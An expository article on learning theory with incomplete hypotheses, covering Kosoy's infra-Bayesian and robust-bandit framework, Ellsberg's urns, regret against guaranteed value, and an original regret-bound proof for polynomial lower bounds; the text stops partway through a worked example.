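# Learning with incomplete hypotheses about an environment, such as lower bounds on reward

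## Why exact models of the environment are too much to ask

Learning theory studies how much a learner can achieve from limited experience, and what it must assume about the world to do so. Most theory of learning by trial and error assumes that one of the descriptions of the environment the learner starts with is exactly right. Learning with incomplete hypotheses relaxes that assumption. An incomplete hypothesis, such as "this action gives an average reward of at least 3", limits how the environment may behave without fully specifying it. The learner tries to do as well as the best correct hypothesis guarantees, whatever happens in the part that hypothesis leaves open. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, has developed the approach since 2017. She came to it through AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and built on older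 work in statistics and economics that uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers.

### Actions, rewards and regret

In each round, the learner takes an action, and the outcome carries a reward, a number that the learner tries to make large over many rounds. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a bird in front of three levers. When the bird steps on a lever, either seeds tumble out or nothing happens. Each lever has its own fixed probability of releasing seeds, which the bird does not know. Learning theorists call this a multi-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines, and they call the actions arms. In a bandit, past actions do not affect the odds in later rounds, so a lever is equally likely to release seeds however often the bird has used it.

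A small change to the mechanism makes rewards depend on the bird's past choices. Suppose a lever gives a reward with probability 1/2 if it was the last one the bird visited, and always gives one otherwise. The environment now has a state, and the bird has to plan its route to do well. Reinforcement learning studies such loops in general, and bandits are the special case without states.

A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, possibly by a random draw. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the action and gives the probabilities of the next outcome. A hypothesis class is the set of candidate environments the learner starts with, before it has observed anything.

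To judge a policy, theorists compare it with what an informed player would have earned. In a bandit with T rounds, write μ* for the average reward of the best arm and r₁, …, r_T for the rewards that the learner collects. Its regret is

T·μ* − E[r₁ + … + r_T],

where E stands for the expected value. If the three levers pay with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a bird that knows this expects 80 helpings of seed in 100 rounds. A bird that divides its time evenly expects 50, so its regret is 30, and after 1,000 rounds it is 300. That bird never learns. A learner that does learn has regret that grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In environments with states the comparison is between whole policies: the expected total reward of the best policy for the actual environment, minus the learner's.

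### One bandit under three assumptions

The lowest achievable regret depends on what the learner may assume. Kosoy set out the possibilities using a bandit whose arms are all the numbers between 0 and 1. Rewards also lie between 0 and 1, and there is no noise, so arm x always gives the same reward r(x).

Suppose first that r is a polynomial of degree at most d. This setting is realizable, meaning that some hypothesis in the class describes the environment exactly. Learning is then easy, because the rewards of d + 1 different arms determine all d + 1 coefficients. For example, with d = 2, suppose the learner tries the arms 0, ½ and 1 and receives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Only one parabola passes through those points, r(x) = 0.2 + 1.4x − 1.2x², and it peaks at x = 7/12 with a reward of about 0.608. After three rounds, the learner knows the best of infinitely many arms and its reward without having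 tried it.

In an agnostic setting, the learner does not assume that any hypothesis is correct, including the one about the shape of r, but it must still compete with the best policy in a given class, here the best single arm. From the same three observations, it now learns about only those three arms. The reward could be 1 at x = 0.3 and zero at every other arm it has not tried. More observations do not help. If one arm chosen at random pays 1 and all others pay zero, any algorithm will miss that arm with probability 1 in any finite number of rounds, so its regret is the full T. Although the arms lie on a line, this does not help the learner without an assumption that relates the rewards of neighbouring arms.

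Kosoy's third version keeps the polynomials but treats them as lower bounds on the reward. Under each hypothesis, every arm x gives a reward of at least f(x), where f is a polynomial of degree at most d with values between 0 and 1. The hypothesis doesn't specify how far above f the reward lies or what shape it takes. She called this setting quasi-realizable. Some hypothesis is correct, though possibly incomplete, and the learner has to reach a reward at least as high as the highest peak among all the correct lower bounds. For example, the true reward might follow the earlier parabola except at a few scattered arms where it is higher, reaching 1 at one of them. The learner has to secure only 0.608 or more, so it doesn't need to find that arm, and the polynomials are as useful for this as they were in the realizable case. Kosoy suggested always trying the best arm of the most favourable bound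 still consistent with the data. She expected this to converge fast when d is small, though she had not derived a rate.

In this third setting, the learner in effect assumes nothing about r, because the constant polynomial f = 0 lies below every possible reward function and the class therefore always contains at least one correct hypothesis. The guarantee is only as good as the best correct bound in the class. If the only correct bounds are close to zero, as they are when the reward is a single spike, the guarantee is nearly worthless. If r happens to be a polynomial of low degree, it is its own best lower bound, and the learner must find the true maximum, as in the realizable setting. A poor class of bounds only lowers the guaranteed reward, whereas a wrong assumption about the exact shape of r can void a realizable guarantee altogether.

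### An agent smaller than its world

Enlarging a wrong hypothesis class works for some environments, but not for those more complex than anything the learner can compute. Kosoy gave several reasons to expect such environments in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. A learner has to work with all its hypotheses at once, so each must take less computation than the learner itself. Its hypothesis class therefore cannot include the learner, or an environment that contains the learner or a copy of it. Self-reference also creates a paradox, because an agent that receives a prediction of its own next action can do the opposite, so no prediction it receives is certain to come true.

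Other agents raise the same problem. When two players try to model each other, the more powerful one may be able to include the weaker among its hypotheses, but usually they cannot both do this. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) make this central to their case against realizability. They argue that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, and that it fails when the environment contains agents of similar or greater power, such as ones that run similar source code or can predict what the learner will do. In repeated games, a strategy that does well against every strategy in some class may itself fall outside the class, and finding a general and natural class without this defect is still an open problem.

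Whether an environment is realizable thus depends on the learner's computing power as well as on the environment. In September 2020, Kosoy argued in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that with enough computation, a single human mind could become realizable for a learning algorithm while the world at large remains far from realizable. An algorithm that works only in realizable settings might then learn to imitate a person, and through the imitation reason passably about a world it could never have modelled directly. So algorithms designed for realizable settings may still work in practice when realizability fails, but the theorem that they will succeed no longer applies.

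A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a weight for each hypothesis, and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the data well. By the merging-of-opinions theorem, the learner's predictions converge to what actually happens if one of the hypotheses is exactly right, but there is no general guarantee if none is. Some results still hold for ergodic environments, roughly those that settle into a stationary pattern, but Kosoy considers that assumption too strong for realistic cases, since most of what is interesting in the world happens before it settles.

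Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, asked Kosoy why a learner could not simply spread a probability distribution over whatever a hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy answered with the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. A hypothesis might say that all the bits in even positions are zero and place no restriction on the odd ones. Any single distribution over sequences also makes definite predictions about the odd bits, and because the learner has to be able to compute them, they are the predictions of a fairly simple process. The real odd bits may not come from such a process, and may even be uncomputable. Bayesian agents, she said, have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

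Even fair coin flips, which seem the most harmless way to fill the gap, can do damage. Suppose hypothesis A correctly says that even bits are always zero and models the odd bits as coin flips. A rival, B, says that odd bits are always one and that even bits are zero with probability 0.6. If all the odd bits so far have been ones, A gave each pair of bits a probability of 0.5 and B gave it 0.6, so after 100 pairs Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favour of B by 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. The learner now expects the next even bit to be zero only six times in ten. It will keep turning down a ticket that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if that bit is zero, although the correct half of A implies a sure gain of 30 cents. Adding the hypothesis "even bits zero, odd bits one" would fix this case. It would not help if the odd bits followed a pattern too complicated for any hypothesis in the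 class and a wrong rival happened to fit them a little better than coin flips do.

### The cost of assuming nothing

If exact hypotheses are too much to ask, the standard alternative is an agnostic guarantee, under which the learner comes close to the best member of its hypothesis class even when no member is exactly right. In large parts of learning theory, this takes surprisingly little extra data. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2024) describes the equivalence of realizable and agnostic learnability as a fundamental phenomenon of the field that holds for standard classification, regression and several newer variants. In those settings, a class that is learnable when one of its members is exactly right (the realizable case) is also learnable agnostically. However, agnostic learning often takes more computing time. Kosoy and Pathak note that supervised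 learning has many natural examples where the realizable version is easy to compute and the agnostic one is intractable.

In supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels for given examples, it can use each labelled example to score every hypothesis in the class, including those it is not using. It can then choose the hypothesis with the best total score. When actions affect what the learner observes, some of these scores are missing. For example, a bandit learner observes only the reward of the arm it chose.

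This is manageable when there are few arms. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, where the rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round, achieve regret of about √(NT) with N arms over T rounds, measured against the best single arm in hindsight. But multiplying the number of arms by 100 multiplies this bound by 10, and once N reaches T the bound is about T, which is the most a learner can lose when rewards are between 0 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak call the situation hopeless for large finite classes of policies, and impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite ones, as the example of the spike on the interval from 0 to 1 shows.

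The gaps are wider when the environment has states, because to know how another policy would have done, the learner would have to know what would have followed had it acted on that policy from the start. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each step, the learner can restart as often as it likes, and exactly one sequence of actions leads to a reward. There are 2²⁰ sequences, a little over a million, and if nothing connects them, each failed attempt rules out only one. More computing power would not help, because what the learner lacks is experience. Research between 2021 and 2025 looked for conditions under which agnostic reinforcement learning is possible, and found some. Kosoy and Pathak summarize the agnostic case as usually statistically intractable, meaning that it needs an infeasible amount of data, with good bounds only for very simple problems.

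Learners that act are therefore worse off than learners that only predict. The realizable guarantee does not apply when none of their hypotheses describes the environment exactly, and the agnostic guarantee is mostly unattainable for them. These difficulties are the reason to consider a weaker benchmark. Showing that such a benchmark is attainable, and that it is worth attaining, requires separate theorems.

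### From incomplete models to robust bandits

Kosoy's idea has changed its name several times. In 2017 she wrote about forecasting with "incomplete models". The next name was "quasi-Bayesianism", for agents that hold a prior over incomplete hypotheses and update it somewhat as a Bayesian would. The example with the polynomials is from this stage, so it predates the end of 2020. Late that year Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the developed theory online as infra-Bayesianism. A further strand, "Infra-Bayesian physicalism", followed a year later and was the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

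Economists and decision theorists had long used the theory's central object, a convex set of probability distributions, to represent uncertain belief, under the heading of imprecise probability. Kosoy said on AXRP that she knew that literature only vaguely when she began, and that she saw her main contribution, with Appel, as connecting it to reinforcement learning.

The work entered mainstream learning theory through bandit problems. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University (2024) and a 2025 journal article treated "imprecise bandits", in which each hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of distributions. The learner is judged against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy renamed these problems robust bandits in a 2025 conference paper, and Kosoy and Pathak kept the new name in October 2026. Other researchers, working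 on different problems, have also come to use partial specifications. In work on partial concept classes, a hypothesis may return "don't know" for some inputs. In a framework that Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David published in 2026, it returns a set of acceptable labels, and the learner may guess any of them.

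## What an incomplete hypothesis says, and what regret means for it

An incomplete hypothesis allows many probability distributions over the outcomes of an action, so it doesn't determine the action's expected reward. To compare actions, a learner needs another measure of their value, and the theory uses the smallest expected reward that the hypothesis allows for each action. Economists had arrived at this rule decades earlier, partly because of a puzzle about two urns.

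### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, published the puzzle in 1961. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn II holds 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball from each urn, and a bet pays $100 if the ball from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. Most people value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but they value either bet on urn II less than either bet on urn I.

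Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), shows that no Bayesian prior explains this. If someone assigns probability p to red in urn II and cares only about expected money, the bet on red is worth 100p dollars and the bet on black 100(1 − p), so together they are worth $100. The two bets on urn I also total $100, whatever probability the person assigns to red there. The two bets on urn II therefore cannot both be worth less than each of the bets on urn I.

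A range of probabilities does explain it. Suppose the person considers every probability of red in urn II from 0.4 to 0.6 possible, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that range. The bets on red and black in urn II are then worth $40 each, because the probability of either color may be as low as 0.4. Both bets on urn I are still worth $50.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule, which they called maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. One axiom is a preference for hedging. If a fair coin decides whether to bet on red or on black in urn II, the chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ whatever the urn contains. The coin toss is therefore worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $40. For someone with a single prior, such a toss is never worth more than the better of the two bets.

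Ellsberg's puzzle concerns how people choose, and it doesn't show that a machine should choose the same way. The axioms make a stronger case for judging by the worst case, but a committed Bayesian will reject the one about hedging. A learner also has a more practical reason to look at the worst case. If a hypothesis is correct, the learner can count on at least its worst-case reward, even with no sensible way to assign probabilities to what the hypothesis leaves open. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight.

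### From credal sets to regret

The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is a simple credal set, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and closed if it contains its limit points. Neither condition restricts what a hypothesis can express about rewards. The expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its parts, so adding mixtures to a set never lowers the minimum expected reward.

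In a robust bandit, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to each arm x. When the learner plays x, it observes an outcome y and works out its reward r(x, y) by a rule it knows. The lower expectation of the reward from arm x under h is

v_h(x) = the minimum of E_P[r(x, y)] over all distributions P in h(x),

and the guaranteed value of h is the lower expectation of its best arm:

V_h = the maximum of v_h(x) over all arms x.

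The theory treats whatever the hypothesis leaves open as the choice of an imagined opponent, called nature. Kosoy and Pathak set out each round as a short game. The learner picks an arm, nature picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis h* assigns to that arm, and chance draws an outcome from it. Nature sees the arm and the whole history first, and it may change its choice from round to round. Over T rounds, the learner's regret against the guarantee is

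R_T = T·V_h* − E[r₁ + … + r_T].

This is the usual regret formula with V_h* in place of the best arm's average reward μ*. The learner doesn't know h* and has to keep the regret small whatever nature does within the credal sets. Because nature's choice can depend on the arm selected, tossing a coin between two arms doesn't provide the hedge it does in Ellsberg's problem. To include that hedge, a modeller has to list the coin toss as a separate arm.

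The statement "this arm pays 1 with probability at least 0.7" is an incomplete hypothesis about an arm that otherwise pays nothing. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives the payment a probability between 0.7 and 1. The expected reward equals that probability, so the lower expectation is 0.7. If the arm in fact pays with probability 0.8 in some rounds and 0.9 in others, the hypothesis is true, because both distributions belong to the credal set. Every exact hypothesis with a fixed mean is then false, and this can show up in the data. For example, if 1,000 rounds at 0.8 come before 1,000 rounds at 0.9, the arm pays about 800 times in the first half and 900 times in the second, whereas a fixed mean of 0.85 predicts about 850 payments in each half, with a standard deviation of 11. An exact hypothesis that includes the switch would fit, but the designer would have had to think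 of including that pattern.

The hypotheses "at least 0.5" and "at least 0.8" are also true of this arm. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows several hypotheses to be true at once. A regret bound that holds for every hypothesis in the class holds for all the true ones together, so the learner has to match the highest value that any of them guarantees. Here that is 0.8 per round, or 1,600 over the 2,000 rounds. A learner that always plays this arm earns 1,700 in expectation, so its regret is −100. If a second arm pays half the time, a learner that plays only that arm has a regret of 600.

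At the other extreme, a hypothesis can allow every distribution for every arm. Like the constant bound f = 0 among the polynomials, it is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward, which a learner achieves whichever arms it chooses.

Two true hypotheses can guarantee more reward together than either does alone. Suppose the outcome of an arm is red, green or blue, and only green gives a reward. Neither "never red" nor "never blue" guarantees any reward alone, since every outcome could be the other losing color. If both are true, every outcome is green and the arm always gives a reward. The benchmark includes this stronger guarantee only if the class also contains the combined hypothesis "never red and never blue".

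A hypothesis can also restrict outcomes without referring to the reward. In the journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), Kosoy describes a town where each arm is a setting of the traffic lights. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The hypothesis fixes the expected number of trips on the crossing road and the expected total number of trips from the residential area. It doesn't specify how many of those trips go to the beach and how many to the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights. The reward is minus the total time drivers spend at red lights.

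Suppose that residents make 600 trips a day, that the crossing road carries 400, and that each light has a cycle of 60 seconds. If every road has 30 seconds of red, a driver waits 7.5 seconds on average at each intersection, and the total wait is 10,500 seconds a day however the residents split between the beach and the cinema. If the beach road instead gets 40 seconds of green and the cinema road 20, the total falls to about 8,700 seconds when everyone goes to the beach but rises to about 14,700 when everyone goes to the cinema. The even setting therefore has the better lower expectation. The learner needs only the two expected numbers of trips to work this out, without predicting where people will go.

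### How this differs from other partial and robust models

Engineers have long planned for the worst member of a set of models, but they usually know the set in advance. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, trace this approach in reinforcement learning to work from 2005 on robust Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next state may be any in a given set. According to Appel and Kosoy, most later learning algorithms for these problems assume that the set is a ball around some central model and that the learner trains on that central model, for example in a simulator. In a robust bandit, the learner doesn't know which credal set belongs to which arm, and it learns only from the outcomes nature produces. It may never discover the whole set, but the parts nature never uses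 don't harm it.

In an adversarial bandit, the opponent sets the rewards of all the arms before the learner chooses, so the learner can be compared with the best arm in hindsight. In a robust bandit, nature picks a distribution only for the arm that the learner plays, so, as Kosoy points out, hindsight is not defined. When there are many arms, regret bounds for adversarial bandits also require the reward to depend on the arm in a regular way, such as linearly. The robust model requires only the credal set to depend on the arm in a regular way, so the reward itself can change abruptly. In the traffic example, a small change in the lights could cause a large change in the reward, because drivers might suddenly switch roads when a red phase passes some threshold.

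Some theorists keep exact models and allow for a bounded error. Their regret bounds include a term proportional to the number of rounds, T, whose coefficient reflects how far the environment is from the nearest model. If the coefficient is 0.05, the term is 500 after 10,000 rounds, and more data doesn't shrink it relative to T. Appel and Kosoy object that such bounds typically require a model to be accurate everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail badly in particular regions. A model with an error of 0.01 for most actions and 0.5 for a few has a worst error of 0.5. An incomplete hypothesis can describe most actions precisely and leave those few unspecified, which loses nothing unless one of the few would have offered the best guarantee.

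Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, also build hypotheses out of partial statements. They describe each observation as a list of features. A "law" predicts some of the features from the history and the next action, and makes no prediction about the others. If an observation consists of 20 constant binary features, there are 2²⁰ possible environments, but 40 laws, two for each feature, are enough to build them all. Each contradiction eliminates at least one law and every environment that relies on it, so the bound on the learner's errors grows with the number of laws rather than the number of environments. However, the laws that make up an environment must together predict every feature without conflicting. Each combination is thus an exact description of an environment, and the theorem assumes that one of these descriptions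 is true, so the setting is still realizable.

Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran developed a theory of classification with partial concept classes, whose hypotheses may return "don't know". In the realizable setting, the learner never sees an input on which the true hypothesis returns "don't know". The gaps therefore express an assumption about the data, for example that no points lie close to the boundary between two categories. In a robust bandit, by contrast, nature can choose anything the hypothesis leaves open, and the learner receives the resulting reward.

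Filan's question, why a learner shouldn't simply complete its hypotheses, also arises in classification. According to *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023), one of the central questions of the original work was whether a learnable partial class always gets its learnability from some class of complete functions that extends it. For ordinary classification, the answer is no. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) recounts that Alon and colleagues found a partial class that is easy to learn but that no complete class with a bounded VC dimension can represent. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, and a complete class is learnable only if this number is finite. Completing the hypotheses can therefore make an easy problem impossible, which firmly answers Filan's question for classification.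 The result doesn't automatically carry over to bandits.

### Whether the guarantee is too low a standard

Kosoy concedes that the learner must settle for "a weaker notion of regret". Suppose a hypothesis guarantees 0.7 from one arm and places no restriction on a second, which actually pays 0.95 in every round. If the class contains no true hypothesis with a higher guarantee, a learner that stays with the first arm has no regret in this weaker sense, even though it gives up 0.25 per round. Worst-case valuation can also make an agent far too cautious. Someone who considers every mixture of balls in Ellsberg's second urn possible assigns zero value to a bet on either red or black.

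The learner assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves unspecified, but it still explores to find out which hypotheses are true. How cautious it is therefore depends on how the hypotheses are written. Sunehag and Hutter relaxed the axioms of rational choice in much the same way as Gilboa and Schmeidler, but to permit optimism instead of pessimism. They compare an option whose return lies between 0.7 and 0.8 with one whose return lies between 0.2 and 0.85, and argue that an agent with many choices ahead of it may rationally take the second. A learner with incomplete hypotheses would take it in some cases. If the second option has a fixed return and the class contains a separate hypothesis for each possible value, the return is 0.85 under one of them, so a learner that wants low regret under every hypothesis has to try that option. If a single hypothesis instead lets the return vary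 across the whole range from round to round, the option's lower expectation is only 0.2, and the learner has no reason to leave the first option.

The main argument for the weaker benchmark is that the stronger one is often out of reach. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied games that consist of K episodes of H steps each, in which the learner cannot see its opponent's actions. They proved that against the best fixed policy in hindsight, any algorithm can suffer regret of at least the order of

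min(√(2^H · K), K).

With 20 steps per episode, 2^H is about a million, so during the first million episodes the learner can lose as much, up to a constant factor, as if it had learned nothing. After 100 million episodes, the bound is still about a tenth of K. Yet the games are small, with at most two states and two actions for the learner at each step.

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. A hidden string of H bits, the same in every episode, determines which action is correct in each state at each step. The learner receives the high reward at the end only if it gets every step right. If the rest of the game were fixed, the learner could work out the combination one step at a time by watching which states its actions lead to. The opponent prevents this by scrambling the states at random in each episode, so that they look the same whether or not the learner's actions so far were correct.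 The learner gets information only from the final reward, so it has to guess all H bits together, as in a bandit problem with 2^H arms. Hindsight regret compares the learner with the fixed policy that would have opened the lock in every episode.

Tian and colleagues therefore compared the learner with the game's minimax value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does, and gave an algorithm whose average regret against that value shrinks to zero. This is the same kind of benchmark as the guaranteed value. It is never harder to meet than the hindsight benchmark, because the best policy in hindsight earns at least as much as the safest policy would have earned against the same opponent, and the safest policy earns at least the minimax value. In the lock game, the opponent controls the rewards and could have withheld the high one, so the minimax value doesn't include it. Appel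 and Kosoy cite the theorem as their reason for measuring regret against the guarantee.

They also note that the learner benefits when the environment gives more reward than guaranteed. The definition doesn't cap the learner's reward at the guaranteed value, as the regret of −100 in the earlier example shows. If some hypothesis in the class correctly describes the extra reward, its higher guarantee becomes the benchmark. For example, someone who suspects that the second arm always gives at least 0.9 can add that hypothesis to the class. If it is true, a learner with low regret over the enlarged class must get at least about 0.9 per round.

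These replies answer only part of the objection. The exponential bound applies to games with states and an unseen opponent. In a bandit with few arms, algorithms for adversarial bandits do compete with the best arm in hindsight, and they would find the arm that always gives a reward of 0.95. Kosoy and Pathak note that robust bandits with finitely many arms reduce to adversarial ones, so there is little reason to aim only for the guarantee in such problems. The theorem by Tian and colleagues also does not rule out benchmarks between the guarantee and the best result in hindsight.

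Even where the learner can't match the best policy in hindsight, it may earn more than its benchmark, but it doesn't have to try. In the lock game it can meet its benchmark forever without opening the lock. A designer can demand more by adding hypotheses, but a larger class generally takes longer to learn, and the added hypotheses help only if they are true. How much reward a manageable class would guarantee in a realistic environment is an empirical question. Aryal and colleagues built a small agent for problems without states and report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. The agent chooses its actions by their worst case, so this result is weak evidence about how much reward it gives up when the environment is not adversarial.

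## Optimistic fitting of reward lower bounds without noise

Kosoy's bandit with polynomial lower bounds of degree at most d is the simplest setting for studying how quickly a learner can reach the guaranteed value. Arms, rewards and bounds all lie between 0 and 1, and there is no noise. The benchmark is the guaranteed value V, the largest maximum of any correct bound.

### The algorithm and the reason for optimism

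Kosoy's algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Keep every polynomial in the class that is no higher than the observed reward at each arm sampled so far.
2. Among these, take the one with the highest peak.
3. Play the arm where it peaks and record the reward.

At the start, the constant f = 1 is still possible, so the first arm is arbitrary. Later ties can go either way.

Step 1 never eliminates a correct lower bound, because no observed reward can lie below it. The polynomial chosen in step 2 therefore always peaks at V or higher. If the reward in step 3 is below that peak, it refutes the polynomial. Otherwise, the learner has earned at least V. The learner therefore falls short of the benchmark only in rounds that rule out a polynomial.

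Statisticians call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. *A Minimalist Bayesian Framework for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) traces it to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and by Auer and colleagues in 2002. In an ordinary noisy bandit, the optimistic learner computes the highest average reward that is still plausible for each arm given the data, and plays the arm with the largest value. With incomplete hypotheses, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. A learner that was pessimistic about both could settle on f = 0, which no observation refutes, and play any arm forever.

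Refuting one polynomial per bad round is not enough for a guarantee, since the class contains infinitely many. So Kosoy's conjecture of fast convergence needs a further argument. She thought the conjecture was likely to be a special case of some general result about low-dimensional classes.

### A proof that the total regret stays bounded

The following proof is new, not taken from Kosoy or a published paper, so it includes each step for the reader to check. It shows that each bad arm rules out high peaks in a whole neighbourhood, and that the interval from 0 to 1 has room for only a few such neighbourhoods.

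**Step 1: a bad arm stays low.** Suppose the learner plays arm x in some round and receives less than V − ε, for some ε > 0. Every polynomial it chooses later must be no higher than that reward at x, yet must peak at V or higher. If a later choice f peaks at arm y, then

f(y) − f(x) > ε.

In particular, y is not x, so the learner never returns to a bad arm.

**Step 2: polynomials cannot fall quickly.** *Bernstein- and Markov-type inequalities* (Kalmykov, Nagy and Totik, 2021) surveys the classical limits on the derivatives of polynomials. In 1890, A. A. Markov proved that a polynomial of degree n with values between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 has a slope of at most n² there. The polynomials in Kosoy's class have a range half as wide on an interval half as long, so the same bound applies, and the slope of f is at most d². This means f can fall by more than ε only over a distance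 of more than ε/d². Any two bad arms are therefore more than ε/d² apart, and there are fewer than 1 + d²/ε of them. For d = 2 and ε = 0.01, there are at most 400 bad arms.

**Step 3: polynomials are flat at a peak.** The slope of f is zero at a peak strictly between 0 and 1, so f falls away slowly at first. Markov's brother V. A. Markov showed in 1892 that the second derivative on the interval from −1 to 1 is at most n²(n² − 1)/3. Rescaling doubles this, so in Kosoy's class it is at most 2d²(d² − 1)/3. By Taylor's theorem, the drop from an interior peak y to another arm x is at most half of this limit times the squared distance:

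ε < f(y) − f(x) ≤ (d²(d² − 1)/3)·(y − x)² ≤ (d⁴/3)·(y − x)².

Bad arms in the interior are thus more than √(3ε)/d² apart, and there are fewer than 1 + d²/√(3ε) of them. The two end arms, 0 and 1, may not have flat peaks, but the learner can have at most one bad round at each. Altogether, at most

3 + d²/√(3ε)

rounds fall short of V by more than ε. For d = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 26 instead of 400.

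**Step 4: adding up the losses.** A round that falls 0.3 short of V counts as bad for every ε below 0.3. Integrating the number of bad rounds over ε from 0 to 1 therefore gives the sum of all the shortfalls. The regret against the guarantee is no larger than this sum, since rounds that earn more than V only reduce it. Hence, over any number of rounds,

regret ≤ ∫₀¹ (3 + d²/√(3ε)) dε = 3 + 2d²/√3.

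For parabolas (d = 2), the bound is about 7.6, whether the learner plays a hundred rounds or a billion.

A change of variable improves the bound for higher degrees. Write each arm as x = (1 + cos θ)/2, with the angle θ between 0 and π. A polynomial of degree d in x becomes a sum of sines and cosines of degree d in θ. Bernstein's inequality, which also appears in the survey by Kalmykov and colleagues, says that the slope of such a sum is at most d times the largest absolute value it takes. Applying this twice limits the second derivative to d²/2 for functions with values between 0 and 1. The peaks at the end arms are flat in θ as well, so they need no separate treatment. The angles of any two bad arms then differ by more than 2√ε/d, so there are fewer than 1 + πd/(2√ε) bad rounds, and the total regret is at most

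1 + πd.

The same count gives a rate of convergence. If each of the first n rounds fell short by more than ε, n would have to be less than 1 + πd/(2√ε). The best of the first n rewards is therefore at most (πd/(2(n − 1)))² below V. For parabolas, this bound is about 0.001 after 101 rounds.

### How good the bound is

In the realizable case, the d + 1 samples that identify the polynomial each add at most 1 to the regret, so the total is at most d + 1. With lower bounds, the learner has no information about the reward's shape, and its regret against a weaker benchmark is at most 1 + πd. Both limits grow linearly with d.

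No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, at least without randomizing. Let k be d/2, rounded down. Suppose the first k arms that the learner plays all pay nothing. The reward could still be the polynomial

f(x) = c·(x − x₁)²·(x − x₂)²⋯(x − x_k)²,

where x₁, …, x_k are those arms and c makes the highest value 1. It has degree at most d and is zero at every arm the learner has tried. The benchmark is then 1, so the learner has lost k and can never make it up. Since the reward here is itself a polynomial in the class, this lower limit also applies to a learner that is entitled to assume an exact fit.

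| Degree d | Unavoidable in the worst case | Exact polynomial, d + 1 samples | Lower bounds, 1 + πd | Lower bounds, 3 + 2d²/√3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 16.7 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 32.4 | 118.5 |

The proof does not assume that an arm gives the same reward each time. Rewards may change from round to round, even in response to the learner's past actions, as long as they stay above the correct bound. The learner then records the lowest reward it has seen from each arm. A bad round can come very late, because an arm may give high rewards for a long time before it gives a low one, but the total regret stays within the same limit.

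The argument fails when rewards are noisy, because a single unlucky reward could make a correct bound look false. It also fails when the arms form a high-dimensional space, which has room for far more well-separated bad arms than a line does.

The class itself also has a weakness. Its polynomials can't go below zero, so a correct bound must be zero wherever the reward is zero. At an arm strictly between 0 and 1, a nonzero bound can touch zero but not cross it, so each such zero counts as at least two of its at most d roots. If the reward is zero at more than d/2 such arms, the only correct bound is therefore f = 0. A short stretch of arms with zero reward is enough to make the benchmark zero, even if an arm in the middle of a broad hill elsewhere has a reward of nearly 1.

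The remedy is to let the bounds fall as low as −1. Negative bounds add no information, because rewards are never negative. The larger range allows steeper polynomials, and repeating the calculation with it raises the regret limit to 1 + √2·πd. But the benchmark becomes much more informative. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, so for a continuous reward the benchmark approaches the true maximum as d grows. Going from degree 2 to degree 10 raises the regret limit from about 10 to about 45. Over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee improves if the benchmark rises by more than 0.004.

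### A worked run

A smaller class makes the algorithm easy to follow by hand. Let each hypothesis be a parabola of fixed width,

f(x) = h − 4(x − z)²,

with its tip at arm z and a height h of at most 1. The parabolas may go below zero. Let the reward be

r(x) = max(0.3, 0.8 − 4(x − 0.6)²),

a hill that rises to 0.8 at arm 0.6 from a flat floor of 0.3. The tip of a correct bound cannot be higher than the reward at that arm, and the parabola with tip 0.8 at arm 0.6 fits under the reward everywhere. The benchmark is therefore 0.8.

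If arm xᵢ gives reward rᵢ, a parabola that peaks at z can have a height of at most rᵢ + 4(xᵢ − z)². The greatest height still possible at z is the smallest of these limits, or 1 if they are all above 1. The learner plays the arm where this height is greatest. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and breaks ties by going left.

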